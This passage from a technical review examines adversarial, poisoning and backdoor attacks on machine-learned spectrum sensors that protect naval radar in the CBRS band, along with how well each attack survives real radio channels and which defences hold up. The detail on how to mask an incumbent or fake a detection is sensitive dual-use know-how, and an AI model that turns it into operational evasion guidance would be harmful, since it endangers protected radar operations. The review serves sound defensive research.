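The remaining difference is how much power the attacker needs. The extra noise on the neighbouring frequencies has to be about as strong as the radar in its own channel. To hide a radar 20 dB above the noise, the attacker would have to raise the apparent noise level about a hundredfold, and an operator could notice the rise by comparing it with the usual level. A perturbation against a learned sensor might be much weaker than the radar, and the experiments give some idea of how much weaker.

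### Attacks on stored signals

Research on these attacks in radio goes back to a 2018 paper by Sadeghi and Larsson. They attacked VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network that recognises a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a wave. They used 220,000 publicly available signals, each 128 complex samples long, with 11 kinds of modulation. For each wrong answer the network could give, they followed the gradient towards that answer and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced an error. They then used the smallest perturbation they had found across all the wrong answers.

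A perturbation about as strong as the noise made the network misclassify every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios tested. Perturbations at most a tenth as strong still reduced its accuracy considerably. The universal perturbation halved accuracy at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB, while ordinary noise of the same power reduced it much less.

These results do not carry over directly to sensing. Several of the 11 modulations resemble one another, and an attack counted as a success if the network mistook one for any other. A sensor has only two possible outputs, and an attacker who wants to hide a radar must make it report that no radar is present.

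In 2021, Zheng and colleagues tested what they called primary user adversarial attacks on a learned sensor. As Chen, Ge and colleagues describe it, this kind of attack adds a perturbation to the incumbent's signal so that a secondary user fails to detect the signal and transmits over it. If the same transmitter sends both the signal and the perturbation, they arrive at the sensor together, which solves much of the problem of aligning them. An unlicensed transmitter could use this method to hide from an enforcement monitor, though a navy has no reason to hide its radar from a sensor meant to protect it. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) explores a similar idea for secure communication, using perturbations to disguise a transmitted signal's modulation.

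Li, Dai and Zhao (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning-Based Spectrum Sensing Algorithm with Defending Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of white-box attacks on a convolutional network trained to distinguish noise from four kinds of communication signal. The network used 512 samples at a time, and its threshold was set for 10% false alarms. For signals 12 dB below the noise, it detected 94.6% without an attack, 3.1% after the single-step attack and 1.6% after the iterated one. Both rates under attack were below the false-alarm rate, so the sensor was more likely to report an incumbent on an empty channel than on one where an incumbent's signal was under attack.

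Stronger signals were harder to hide. With the largest perturbation in that comparison, an amplitude of 0.1, the network still detected 39% of signals 8 dB below the noise after the single-step attack and 29.1% after the iterated attack. For signals 12 dB below the noise, it detected 1.5% and 1%.

This is the most direct evidence that a perturbation can cause a learned sensor to miss an incumbent, but it assumes an unrealistic attacker. The incumbent's signal is 12 dB below the noise, so it makes up about 6% of the received power. The attacker calculates the perturbation from the received samples, and so exploits noise that arises largely inside the receiver. Li, Dai and Zhao give the perturbation as an amplitude rather than a power ratio, so it's hard to say how strong a transmitter the attack would need.

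Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, tested a design closer to many of the published CBRS detectors. The design converts a wideband recording into a spectrogram and uses YOLOv5, a network built to find objects in photographs, to mark each signal's time and frequency. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines the share of signals the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

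The iterated attack lowered the score by about a third, from 0.815 to 0.534, and raised the share of signals the network missed from 22% to 47%. Random noise with the same limit in the spectrogram left the score almost unchanged. At half the limit, the single-step attack lowered the score to 0.645 and the iterated attack lowered it only to 0.701, so more steps don't guarantee a stronger attack.

The perturbation contained about 1% of the recording's energy on average and 3% at most. These figures include some error from converting the altered spectrogram back into a wave, since converting an unaltered spectrogram changed the wave's amplitude by 4.7%. The percentages are relative to the whole recording, which contained many signals, so the perturbation may have been stronger than the faintest of them.

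The attack adjusts the brightness of each point in the spectrogram and keeps the original phase, so it can darken a signal's mark as well as brighten its surroundings. To darken the mark over the air, a transmitter would have to partly cancel the signal at the antenna. The experiment is good evidence that such a network depends on fine details of the spectrogram, but an outside transmitter could not make all of the same changes.

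### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tests on modulation classifiers still take much the same form as in 2018, but with larger networks and stronger attacks. For example, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses stored signals with 24 kinds of modulation, all 10 dB above the noise. Its attacks include AutoAttack, which combines four methods so that a defence can't pass by resisting only one.

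Foundation models, a newer concern, are large networks that perform many radio tasks from one shared representation of the signal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) warns that a perturbation could affect more applications in such a model than in a network built for one task. If a sensor and an enforcement monitor used the same model, one perturbation might therefore mislead both.

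Other recent results suggest that physical limits protect some detectors. *CITADEL* (2026) describes a system that detects jamming in industrial networks from its effect on the radio channel. In white-box tests, an attacker who kept jamming could not suppress the combined statistic used in the system's first stage without perturbations too large to be physically possible, because the jamming's on-off pattern was too far from normal behaviour. An attacker has similar difficulty removing the evidence measured by the fixed-threshold energy detector.

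*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) is the broadest check on the digital results. It compares attacks on networks that use changes in Wi-Fi signals to identify people or recognise what they are doing. Larger networks were not consistently more robust, and activity recognition was easier to attack than identification. Attacks were much less successful when the researchers restricted how the perturbation could vary over time, across frequencies and between antennas, so testing without these physical constraints greatly exaggerated the danger.

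## Do such attacks survive a real radio channel?

In a typical white-box simulation, the attacker adds the perturbation directly to the numbers that the network reads. That gives it several advantages over an outside transmitter:

- It knows the model and all its parameters.
- It knows the exact recording the sensor is about to classify, including the noise.
- It knows the channel, meaning how the path to the sensor weakens each sample and rotates its phase, or it can ignore the channel altogether.
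- Its perturbation lines up with the recording to the exact sample.

Many studies still leave out the channel. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier studies with its own attack on wireless autoencoders, which use neural networks in place of the usual encoder and decoder. Thirteen of the 17 ignore the path from the attacker to the receiver.

In simulations, an attacker without access to the exact recording or the model can still do a lot of damage. Losing control of phase or timing appears to weaken the attack more.

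### A few centimetres of phase

In the linear model, a perturbation has its full effect on the score only if it arrives with the intended phase. If the path rotates it by an angle φ, the effect is multiplied by cos φ. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. Beyond 90 degrees, the perturbation pushes the score in the wrong direction, with full effect at 180 degrees. At 3.6 GHz, a path 2.1 cm longer than expected causes a 90-degree error.

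An attack sent with a random phase keeps at least half its effect a third of the time and has the opposite effect half the time. That may be good enough to cause a false alarm, but if the attacker is trying to hide a radar, every transmission with the wrong phase makes detection more likely.

The phase also drifts if the attacker's clock and the sensor's run at different rates. At 3.6 GHz, a difference of one part in a million makes the phase turn fully every 278 microseconds. Over 512 samples at 20 million samples per second, the phase drifts by only 33 degrees, which weakens the attack only slightly. Over the 20-millisecond windows that Soltani and colleagues used, it turns 72 times and the perturbation's effects cancel out. Radios usually measure such offsets, and the channel itself, from each other's transmissions, but an attacker can't do this with a coastal sensor that only listens.

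Phase gives less protection to sensors that use spectrograms. Rotating a whole perturbation by the same angle leaves its own spectrogram unchanged, so on an empty channel the phase affects only how the perturbation combines with the noise. When a radar is transmitting, the phase also matters wherever the radar signal and the perturbation overlap in time and frequency.

### Designing the perturbation for the path

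Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, tested what happens when an attacker ignores the channel. They simulated sending the perturbation through a fading channel to the same modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked, with signals 10 dB above the noise. At low power, Sadeghi and Larsson's original attack barely hurt the classifier, because the channel had weakened the perturbation and turned it away from the direction that would fool the network.

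An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it in advance. Dividing each sample of the perturbation by the channel's gain makes it arrive in the intended shape, but wastes power on the samples that the channel weakens most. Suppose the intended perturbation is equally strong at two samples, and the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth. Dividing by the gain puts 99% of the power into the weak sample. If the attacker instead multiplies by the gain (and reverses the phase rotation), most of the power goes into the strong sample. With a linear model, the second method moves the score five times as far for the same power in this example. It also clearly outperformed the first in simulations by Kim and colleagues.

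In the simulated channel, each of the 128 samples has its own gain, as if the path changed completely from one sample to the next. This is harsher than the path between a stationary attacker and a coastal sensor, which would normally stay almost the same for thousands of samples. The attacker would then face one unknown phase rotation and perhaps a few echoes. An attack that ignored the channel could still fail, but probably less completely than in the simulation.

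Noise on the attacker's path is a smaller obstacle than fading, because it leaves the perturbation intact. Zhang and colleagues simulated such noise for their classifier of Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. When the noise was as strong as the signal, the noise alone reduced accuracy to around 70%. Adding a perturbation 5 dB weaker than the noise reduced it to about 20%. They did not simulate fading, but they expect it to make ordinary perturbations less effective unless the attacker is close to the receiver.

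A perturbation designed for one radio path also has little effect on another. When Kim and colleagues targeted one of two receivers, the other was unaffected. To fool both with a single transmission, they had to calculate it from both channels together. Hiding a ship's radar is therefore much harder when several sensors can receive it and any one detection raises the alarm. If the operator requires all the sensors to agree, the attacker needs to fool only one.

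### Attacking without the exact recording

An attacker without the exact recording can still use a universal perturbation. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues built one from 40 collected recordings in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), using much the same method as Sadeghi and Larsson.

When the attacker knew the channel, this universal perturbation did more damage than an attack that used the exact recording but only the channel's statistics. At high power, it also did more damage than an attack that used both the exact recording and the known channel but divided by the channel's gain. In this test, knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing what the receiver had recorded.

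A universal perturbation usually needs more power than one tailored to a specific input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, report results for networks that recognise individual transmitters by small flaws in their hardware. This task differs from sensing, but the networks also work from spectrograms. When the attacker knew the model and the perturbation had a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, tailored perturbations fooled two kinds of recurrent network almost every time, while a universal perturbation succeeded about 80% of the time against one and 60% against the other.

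### Arriving at the right moment

At 20 million samples per second, each sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, and a radio signal travels 15 metres in that time. If an attacker misjudges the path length by 15 metres, the attacking signal arrives a full sample early or late.

Zhang and colleagues shifted their single-step perturbation within the 512-sample window. A shift of even one sample weakened the attack considerably. It kept weakening until the shift reached about 100 samples, but remained more damaging than noise of the same energy. On a set of modulated signals with 128-sample windows, a weak perturbation did no more damage than noise once the shift exceeded ten samples.

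This may be because, as in the linear model, a shifted perturbation pushes each number according to its neighbour's weight. If the weights vary irregularly from sample to sample, these pushes mostly cancel. A slowly changing perturbation would tolerate a shift better, but it could exploit only the slow variations in the weights.

Universal perturbations solve part of this problem because the attacker can repeat one signal regardless of which window the sensor is processing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the signal still has to line up with the start of a window, which the attacker cannot observe.

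Gaps in the perturbation weaken the attack less than shifts do. With 300 of its 512 samples deleted, the perturbation still did more harm than noise with the same number of samples missing. An attacker could therefore listen to the start of a signal and disturb only the rest.

Ma and colleagues modelled this kind of delay for LoRa, a low-power radio system for small devices. Each LoRa packet starts with eight identical, publicly known patterns. Their attacker used the first two to synchronise, waited up to another millisecond and then added the universal perturbation to the rest of the packet. This worked better than transmitting continuously without synchronising, and at higher power it approached the effect of a perfectly aligned perturbation.

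An attacker has far less time when the signal is radar. The pulses that Soltani and colleagues simulated last half a microsecond, in which light travels 150 metres. An attacker would have to detect a pulse, respond and get its own signal to the sensor within that time to cover the pulse. It could try to predict the next pulse from the spacing of earlier ones, but the real pulses in the campaign cited by Baduwal and Paudel were not always regular. A perturbation that adds marks elsewhere in the spectrogram needs less precise timing, since one column of the image usually covers many samples.

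An attack that relies on power avoids most of these problems. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) describes an attacker who needs to transmit only during a radio's short sensing period.

### Attacking without the model

If the model is secret, an attacker can prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. *Application of Adversarial Machine learning in Protocol and Modulation Misclassification* (Krunz, Zhang and Ditzler, 2022), a University of Arizona paper on shared bands, defines a series of attackers who know less and less about the target. Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, later measured how well each attacker does.

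The target was one of their recurrent networks, which was about 91% accurate without an attack. The single-step perturbation had about 6% of the signal's power.

| What the attacker knows about the target network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8% |
| The full design, but not the trained parameters | 19.7% |
| The number, type and order of layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% |
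| Only that it is a recurrent network | 35.6% |
| Nothing (the surrogate is a convolutional network) | 48.4% |

Random guessing among three kinds of signal would be right 33% of the time. The two best-informed attackers pushed the network's accuracy below that level, and the next two brought it down to about that level. Even the attacker who knew nothing about the network cut its accuracy almost in half.

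That attacker still knew which signals the target distinguished and had trained its surrogate on the same data. In a separate test, where the attacker used different training data, the results against the recurrent network were similar to those in the middle rows of the table. A convolutional target was more vulnerable, since the attacker with different data did about as well against it as one who knew its full design.

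A perturbation fitted closely to one model may transfer badly to another. Zhang and colleagues also tried DeepFool, a method that moves a signal towards the nearest decision boundary and stops as soon as the model's answer changes. With full knowledge of the model, DeepFool reduced accuracy to 8.1%, lower than the single-step attack did. When the attacker knew the model's design but not its trained parameters, accuracy was 38.4%, almost twice that under the single-step attack, even though DeepFool used slightly more power. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate model's boundary can easily fail to cross the target's.

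### A surrogate for a spectrum sensor

*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) has the simulation closest to CBRS. An incumbent transmits, and a secondary user decides from 16 samples whether the channel is occupied. To cause a missed detection, the attacker trains a surrogate model on its own recordings of the incumbent. It labels each recording by whether the secondary user then transmits, since transmitting means the secondary user judged the channel idle.

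The surrogate's weakness is that it learns from signals received in a different place from the sensor. The attack became less successful as the attacker moved away from the incumbent, even at the same distance from the sensor. An attacker that received the same distribution of signals as the sensor did worse than one half as far from the incumbent, presumably because the closer attacker received a clearer signal. Off San Diego, an attacker would have to get closer to the warship than the coastal sensor is to gain this advantage.

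The attack's success rose with its power up to a point and then fell, because an overly strong perturbation made the channel look occupied. But when the attacker used the surrogate to choose its power, it did worse than when it transmitted at the maximum allowed.

Some of the tests' assumptions favour the attacker. It always knew its own channel to the sensor, and in most tests it also knew the sensor's exact recording. When it had to use its own recording instead, the attack was less effective overall, and adding power made it weaker still. The labels were also always correct, which an attacker watching CBRS base stations could not count on. Kim and colleagues conclude that attacks do not readily transfer between models over the air.

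The results differ on how much the surrogate's design matters. In the sensing simulation, extra layers made a negligible difference, but both networks were small. Ma and colleagues compared six networks in every combination. A universal perturbation that caused errors in about 90% of packets on the network it was made for caused errors in 87% to 90% on another network when both were recurrent. Between two convolutional networks that differed by two layers, the rate was only 52% to 57%. With ten devices to tell apart, 90% is practically the maximum, because the perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from one device, and that device's own packets are still identified correctly. Keeping a sensor's design secret may therefore help, but an operator can't rely on it.

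### Several antennas

More transmitters do not automatically make an attack stronger. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) divided a fixed amount of power among separate, uncoordinated attackers, and the classifier's accuracy fell no further than with one attacker.

A single attacker with two antennas did better when it sent each sample from whichever antenna had the stronger path at that instant. This was the best method, and it improved with more antennas. Giving more power to the weaker path was worse than having one antenna, and giving more to the stronger path made little difference.

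Part of this gain follows from the fading model. If the two paths fade independently, the stronger one delivers on average 1.5 times the power of a single path, and the best of four delivers about 2.1 times. If the paths changed slowly, switching antennas at every sample would be no better than choosing the better antenna once. An attacker could also send from both antennas so that the signals arrive in phase, which doubles the received power for the same total transmit power, but it would need to know the phase of both paths.

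A coordinated group also risks being detected. Jiang and colleagues consider several attackers who each aim a beam at a different receiver. Some energy from every beam leaks to the other receivers, where it accumulates and may reveal the attack. They propose a neural network that sets each attacker's power to limit the leakage, and tested it in simulations that assume everyone is synchronised.

### Signals from physical radios

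Ma and colleagues came closer to real conditions by recording 20 commercial LoRa transmitters, in two groups of ten, with a software-defined radio two metres away in an office. The attacker trained its surrogate on one group, and the target network had learned to recognise the other. In the hardest test, the attacker also used a different kind of network and synchronised with each packet as described above.

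A perturbation 18 dB below the signal, or about 1.6% of its power, fooled the target on 81.7% of packets (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%). Noise of the same power fooled it less than 1% of the time. Universal perturbations still worked on recordings from later days, so the attacker would not have to retrain constantly.

However, the researchers never transmitted the perturbation. They added it in software to the processed spectrogram that the network takes as input, so it did not have to correspond to a real radio wave, pass through an amplifier or survive an unknown path. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can build a useful surrogate from its own equipment, but it does not test the channel problem. The receiver also had a strong signal at close range, unlike a sensor listening for a distant ship.

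### Sending a message at the same time

An unlicensed transmitter that hides from an enforcement monitor by adding the perturbation to its own signal is constrained differently, because its intended receiver must still decode the message and the perturbation interferes with reception there too.

If the partner would normally receive the message 20 dB above the noise, and the sender adds a perturbation 10 dB below the message, the message is only 9.6 dB above the noise and perturbation combined. The most the link can carry, given by Shannon's capacity formula, then falls by half, from about 6.7 to 3.3 bits per sample. A weaker perturbation would reduce capacity less but might not fool the monitor.

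The sender can reduce this problem by choosing perturbations that leave the encoded data readable. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work in which Hameed, György and Gündüz disguised a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper while preserving the error rate at the intended receiver. Later research used the same idea to hide transmissions from learned signal detectors. Keeping the data readable rules out some of the perturbations that would fool the network best. The sender can instead use a fixed universal perturbation, which a partner who knows it can subtract before decoding. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a sensor has no partner and can use any perturbation within its power limit.

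### What a lack of reported attacks would show

Kim, Zhang, Ma and their colleagues all attacked networks they had trained themselves. An attack on a deployed sensor network could easily remain unknown to the public. A false alarm in CBRS looks like a ship that switched on its radar, and only someone who knows the navy's movements could say that no ship was there. A missed detection would look like interference to the ship's crew, and interference has many possible causes. The rules also limit how much an ESC may store about a ship, and neither the navy nor a sensor operator has much reason to publish a weakness.

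A clean public record would therefore be poor evidence that the sensors can resist such attacks. It would be better evidence that frequent, large-scale false alarms are not happening, because licensees would notice if they kept losing their channels. The record could also be clean because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a false alarm can imitate radar pulses without knowing the sensor's model, its recording or the phase of the path.

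## What if the attacker transmits only while the radio is listening or learning?

A radio usually can't detect a faint incumbent while it is transmitting on the same channel, so it divides time into slots and listens briefly at the start of each one. If the channel seems free, it sends data for most of the slot. At the end, the receiver returns a short acknowledgement (ACK) if the data arrived.

An attacker can jam the long data period or send a burst during the short listening period. The radio mistakes the burst for an incumbent's signal and stays silent for the rest of the slot. If listening takes 10% of the slot and data 90%, the burst needs a ninth of the energy that jamming does at the same power. The burst is also harder to notice than jamming, because no transmission fails.

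### Predicting which slots to attack

A burst is wasted if the incumbent is already using the slot. Shi and colleagues therefore designed an attacker who predicts when the radio is about to succeed. They presented the attack in 2018, and Sagduyu and colleagues extended it in 2019. It has three steps:

1. The attacker listens for ACKs, which it doesn't have to decode. The time between two ACKs is always a whole number of slots, so several such intervals reveal the length of a slot. The rise in power when data starts shows where the listening period ends.
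2. The attacker trains its own neural network, a kind of surrogate model. The inputs are its ten latest power readings, and the label is whether an ACK followed.
3. In each later slot, the attacker sends a burst during the listening period if its network predicts an ACK.

The simulation placed an incumbent, a radio, the radio's receiver and the attacker at the corners of a square. All transmitters had the same power. The incumbent's signal reached the radio at about ten times the noise power, and the attacker's burst, sent from the opposite corner, arrived at about five times the noise power. The incumbent used about 80% of the slots. Without an attack, the radio's network made 3 errors in 500 test slots and the attacker's network made 12.

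Normalised throughput is the number of successful transmissions divided by the number of idle slots.

| Attack | Normalised throughput | Share of transmissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 96.94% |
| Burst while listening | 3.13% | 75.00% |
| Jamming the data | 41.67% | 40.82% |
| Corrupted retraining only | 87.27% | 60.76% |
| Corrupted retraining, then bursts | 2.72% | 75.00% |
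| Corrupted retraining, then jamming | 37.27% | 25.95% |

The energy comparison gave the jammer more energy than the attacker used. The jammer had enough for a burst in all 500 listening periods, or to jam 55 data periods, but the attacker's network triggered a burst in only about 100 slots. With the energy for 100 bursts, a jammer could jam about 11 data periods, and throughput would stay near 88%.

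The attack depends little on machine learning, because an attacker could send a burst in every listening period without predicting anything and still stay within the same budget. Prediction saves about four fifths of the energy and makes the bursts rarer, but they do damage because they coincide with listening periods.

The simulation also made the attack easier by keeping every device in place and giving the radio only one channel, with no other to switch to. The attacker has to measure the channel, decide and transmit within a single listening period. On a small embedded computer, the radio's network took 0.31 milliseconds per decision, and the attacker's took about as long. If listening takes a tenth of the slot, a slot would have to last more than 3 milliseconds for the attack to work on that hardware.

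### Corrupting what the radio learns

Some radios regularly retrain their networks on new measurements. An attacker can send its bursts only during retraining and then stop. To find out when the radio retrains, the attacker watches for sudden changes in the accuracy of its own predictions, which suggest that the radio has started using a new model.

This attack harmed the incumbent much more than it harmed the radio's throughput, which fell only to 87.27%. Before the attack, the radio transmitted in 2 of 404 busy slots. After retraining on corrupted data, it transmitted in 69 of 390, so its rate of missed detections rose from 0.5% to 17.7%. Eight of those 69 transmissions still succeeded and count towards the throughput, which would be 80% without them.

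The same bursts that cause false alarms in a finished model can therefore cause missed detections if the model learns from them, probably because of the labels. The training labels record whether the incumbent was really transmitting, so a burst on an idle channel becomes a strong reading labeled "idle". The network learns from such examples that strong readings can be safe to ignore.

Combining both attacks added almost nothing to the effect of bursts alone. The radio made three successful transmissions in each case, and the percentages differ only because one run had 96 idle slots and the other 110.

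### Deliberate mistakes as a defence

Sagduyu and colleagues propose a defence that corrupts the attacker's training data in turn. The radio occasionally acts against its sensor's output, transmitting when the channel seems busy or staying silent when it seems idle. The attacker then sees misleading ACKs and trains a worse network. The radio does this in slots where its own network is most confident, because wrong actions there should mislead the attacker most.

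Throughput under the burst attack rose from 3.13% to 15.63% with deliberate mistakes in 10% of slots. It peaked at 76.04% with mistakes in 60% of slots and fell to 56.25% at 80%.

The peak looks much less impressive once the radio's failed transmissions are counted. Only 18.07% of its transmissions succeeded, which means it transmitted in 404 of the 500 slots. Only 96 slots were idle, so at least 308 of those transmissions fell in slots the incumbent was using. A radio that ignored its sensor and transmitted in every slot would do better on both measures, with a throughput of about 99% and a success rate of about 19%. Much of the recovered throughput therefore seems to come from no longer protecting the incumbent, which would be unacceptable if the incumbent were a naval radar.

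Sagduyu and colleagues recognise the interference problem and suggest that the receiver could mislead the attacker instead, by withholding some ACKs and sending others when no data has arrived. In slots that seem busy, the transmitter would send only a one-bit flag telling the receiver to send a false ACK. They expect throughput to be at least as good but did not simulate this version separately. Throughput may be worse, because the attacker's burst also makes an idle slot seem busy, and the radio would then send the flag instead of data.

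They tested the defence only against an attacker who doesn't expect it. One who does could adapt in several ways:

- It could send a burst in every listening period, so that it no longer needs predictions.
- It could train on its own measurements of the incumbent instead of on ACKs. In the simulation, it was as close to the incumbent as the radio was.
- It could collect its training data before the radio starts making mistakes.

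The last of these exploits the way the radio sets its level of defence. The radio tries different levels and keeps the one that gives the highest throughput. When nobody is attacking, that level is zero. The attacker only listens while it gathers training data, so the radio keeps the defence off and makes no deliberate mistakes. By the time the attack lowers throughput, the attacker has already trained a network on ACKs from the undefended radio. Keeping the defence on permanently would avoid this, but it would also lower throughput when there is no attacker.

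### The same attack next to a radar

In their 2021 paper on 5G, Sagduyu and colleagues apply the attack to CBRS. A learned ESC sensor uses 200 power readings to detect whether a radar is present, and a 5G base station transmits if the sensor reports an idle channel. Without an attack, the simulated sensor correctly identified every idle channel and detected 94.4% of the radar transmissions. The attacker's network identified every slot that would end in an ACK and misclassified 4.8% of the others.

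With enough energy to jam the data in 20% of slots, the attacker reduced throughput by 19.08%. Using the same energy to jam the short period before the data in every slot reduced throughput by 100%.

The second result may not come from misleading the sensor. The paper first describes the short period as the sensing period, but in the results it calls it the base station's "pilot signal". A pilot is a known signal that helps a receiver correct for the effects of the radio path, so jamming it can stop communication even if the sensor works. The sensor's output also controls the base station in each slot of the simulation, whereas in CBRS the output goes through a SAS that has up to 300 seconds to act on it.

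### Poisoned labels that strengthen a jamming signal

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*, combined a weak jamming signal with poisoned training data. The jamming signal resembles noise and puts its energy mainly at frequencies where the genuine signal has little, which makes it harder to notice. On its own, the jamming signal was a weak attack, less effective than the single-step gradient method.

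The attacker adds two kinds of mislabelled example to the training data. One is a genuine signal plus the jamming signal, labelled "no signal". The other is the jamming signal alone, labelled "signal". The sensor learns to reverse its answer when the jamming signal is present, so the attacker can make it miss a genuine signal or report one that isn't there.

They simulated this attack on a 33-layer network that looks for correlations in the received samples. For signals 10 dB above the noise, the network was right 92% of the time without an attack. The iterated gradient attacks lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, and the poisoned attack lowered it by nearly 40, almost to the 50% that guessing would achieve. But the poisoned attack needed a large enough jamming signal to have much effect. It also worked less well on weak signals, and at 6 dB below the noise it did less damage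 than the single-step method.

The poisoned attack's main advantage was that it remained just as effective when the attacker did not know the network, whereas the gradient attacks lost much of their effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the changed training data. Keeping a sensor's design secret therefore offers little protection if an attacker can reach its training set. But that access is a strong assumption, because the attacker has to insert false examples and choose their labels.

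### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or Trojan, is a more selective kind of poisoning, because the finished model makes mistakes only when the trigger is present. A sensor with such a trigger could pass a detection test, because the test recordings would not contain the trigger, and still miss a radar whenever the attacker transmitted the trigger.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) introduced the idea to radio in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They took signals with one kind of modulation, rotated their phase slightly and labelled them as another kind. Poisoning 10% of the samples this way was enough for the rotation to trigger the wrong classification more than 90% of the time at every noise level tested. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed close to normal.

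They also tried three defences. Randomly rotating the training signals cut accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, and rotating the test signals as well cut it to 37%. A statistical search for outliers missed attacks that poisoned only a few samples. Grouping the signals by the network's internal responses separated clean from poisoned samples with more than 98% accuracy. However, the classifier that separated the groups was trained on samples already known to be clean or poisoned, which an operator looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

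Newer triggers are harder to find. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) use the transmitter's amplifier to produce the trigger. The attacker slightly strengthens the parts of a signal that are already near the amplifier's limit, so the amplifier clips them. The resulting distortion spreads through the signal and looks like an ordinary hardware flaw. In simulations, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the signals poisoned, while two earlier attacks needed 12% and 15% to do as well.

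Three standard defences failed to find this trigger. The first looks for a small pattern that pushes every signal into the same class, the second checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable when the input changes, and the third groups signals by the network's internal responses, much like the method that worked in 2019.

In a second paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), Salmi and Bogucka estimate which part of a signal most influences a classifier and put the trigger there. The attacker has the training data but does not know the model. Against a convolutional network, the trigger worked 69% of the time in very heavy noise and 80% of the time with strong signals. The same three defences did little better, and the grouping method caught about 8% of cases. For the other two defences, the papers report practically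 identical scores even though the triggers differ. This is odd, so it would be unwise to count the papers as two independent tests of those defences.

In both papers the attacker alters the signal before transmission, so the attacker need not break into the system that stores the recordings. But the altered signals also need false labels. An outsider at sea could send altered signals to a coastal sensor but would not normally decide how the operator labels them.

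The attacker also has to deliver the trigger at the right time. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, simulated a receiver that uses neural networks to recover the meaning of a transmission, in this case what an image shows. The trigger was a weak, noise-like signal sent over the air. It worked well when it arrived at the same position in the transmission as during training, but its success fell almost to chance at a different position. Training with triggers at five random positions preserved 94.6% of the original success rate, and ten positions preserved 91.5%. An attacker who controls the training can therefore make the trigger work despite small timing errors. They also found that a defender could protect the receiver by training it on other trigger-like signals with correct labels.

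None of these four trigger studies tested a spectrum sensor. Liu and colleagues' jamming signal is the closest equivalent, because it is also a trigger that the sensor learned from false labels.

An operator could also get a trigger from someone else's model. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes a growing market in ready-made neural networks for controlling mobile networks, driven by training costs that individual operators can't afford. A radar detector built from a downloaded model or a public dataset could inherit any hidden trigger, even if the operator did all its own work correctly.

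### Sensors that listen all the time

An ESC sensor does not transmit data, so it does not need to alternate between listening and sending. If it listens continuously, the attacker has no short listening period to target. This makes hiding a radar even harder, because a detector can examine 3,000 windows of 20 milliseconds in the 60 seconds an ESC has to detect a radar. The attacker would have to spoil every window that contains radar pulses.

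Continuous listening makes false alarms easier to cause, because a fake radar signal can arrive at any time and the attacker doesn't need to predict successful transmissions. A false alarm may also do more damage. Each burst in the slotted simulation silences one radio for one slot, while a false report from an ESC can lead a SAS to suspend many base stations or move them to other channels.

A separate sensor network also gives its operator more control over training, because a model that stays fixed after installation never learns from bursts at the coast. If the sensors retrained on their own recordings and used their own outputs as labels, each error an attacker caused would also become a false label. People could check the labels, but this would help less with faint signals than with clear ones.

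*Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* describes a defence that protects the shared model even if most of the radios are malicious. The defence relies on a small set of trustworthy labelled recordings, which a fusion centre collects with the incumbent's help. To help in this way in CBRS, the navy would have to confirm when its radars were transmitting, which is the kind of information that the confidentiality rules protect.

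The listening period would become a target again if base stations did their own sensing. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) emulates such a system off Waikiki Beach in Honolulu, where a CBRS base station must itself detect the radar of a passing ship. If that base station paused its transmissions to listen, an attacker could time bursts to the pauses, though a false alarm would silence one base station instead of those along a whole stretch of coast.

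## What if some sensors send false reports?

A hill or a building can hide an incumbent's signal from one sensor while another nearby receives it clearly. In cooperative sensing, several sensors therefore report to a fusion centre, which combines their reports into one decision. A report may be a one-bit answer ("signal" or "no signal") or the energy the sensor measured.

Suppose nine sensors are in range of the same radar, they send one-bit reports, and every honest sensor is right. The number of liars needed to reverse the decision depends on the fusion rule:

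| Fusion rule | Liars needed to fake a radar | Liars needed to hide a radar |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 1 | 9 |
| Majority | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted by reliability | 3 | 7 |
| All sensors must agree | 9 | 1 |

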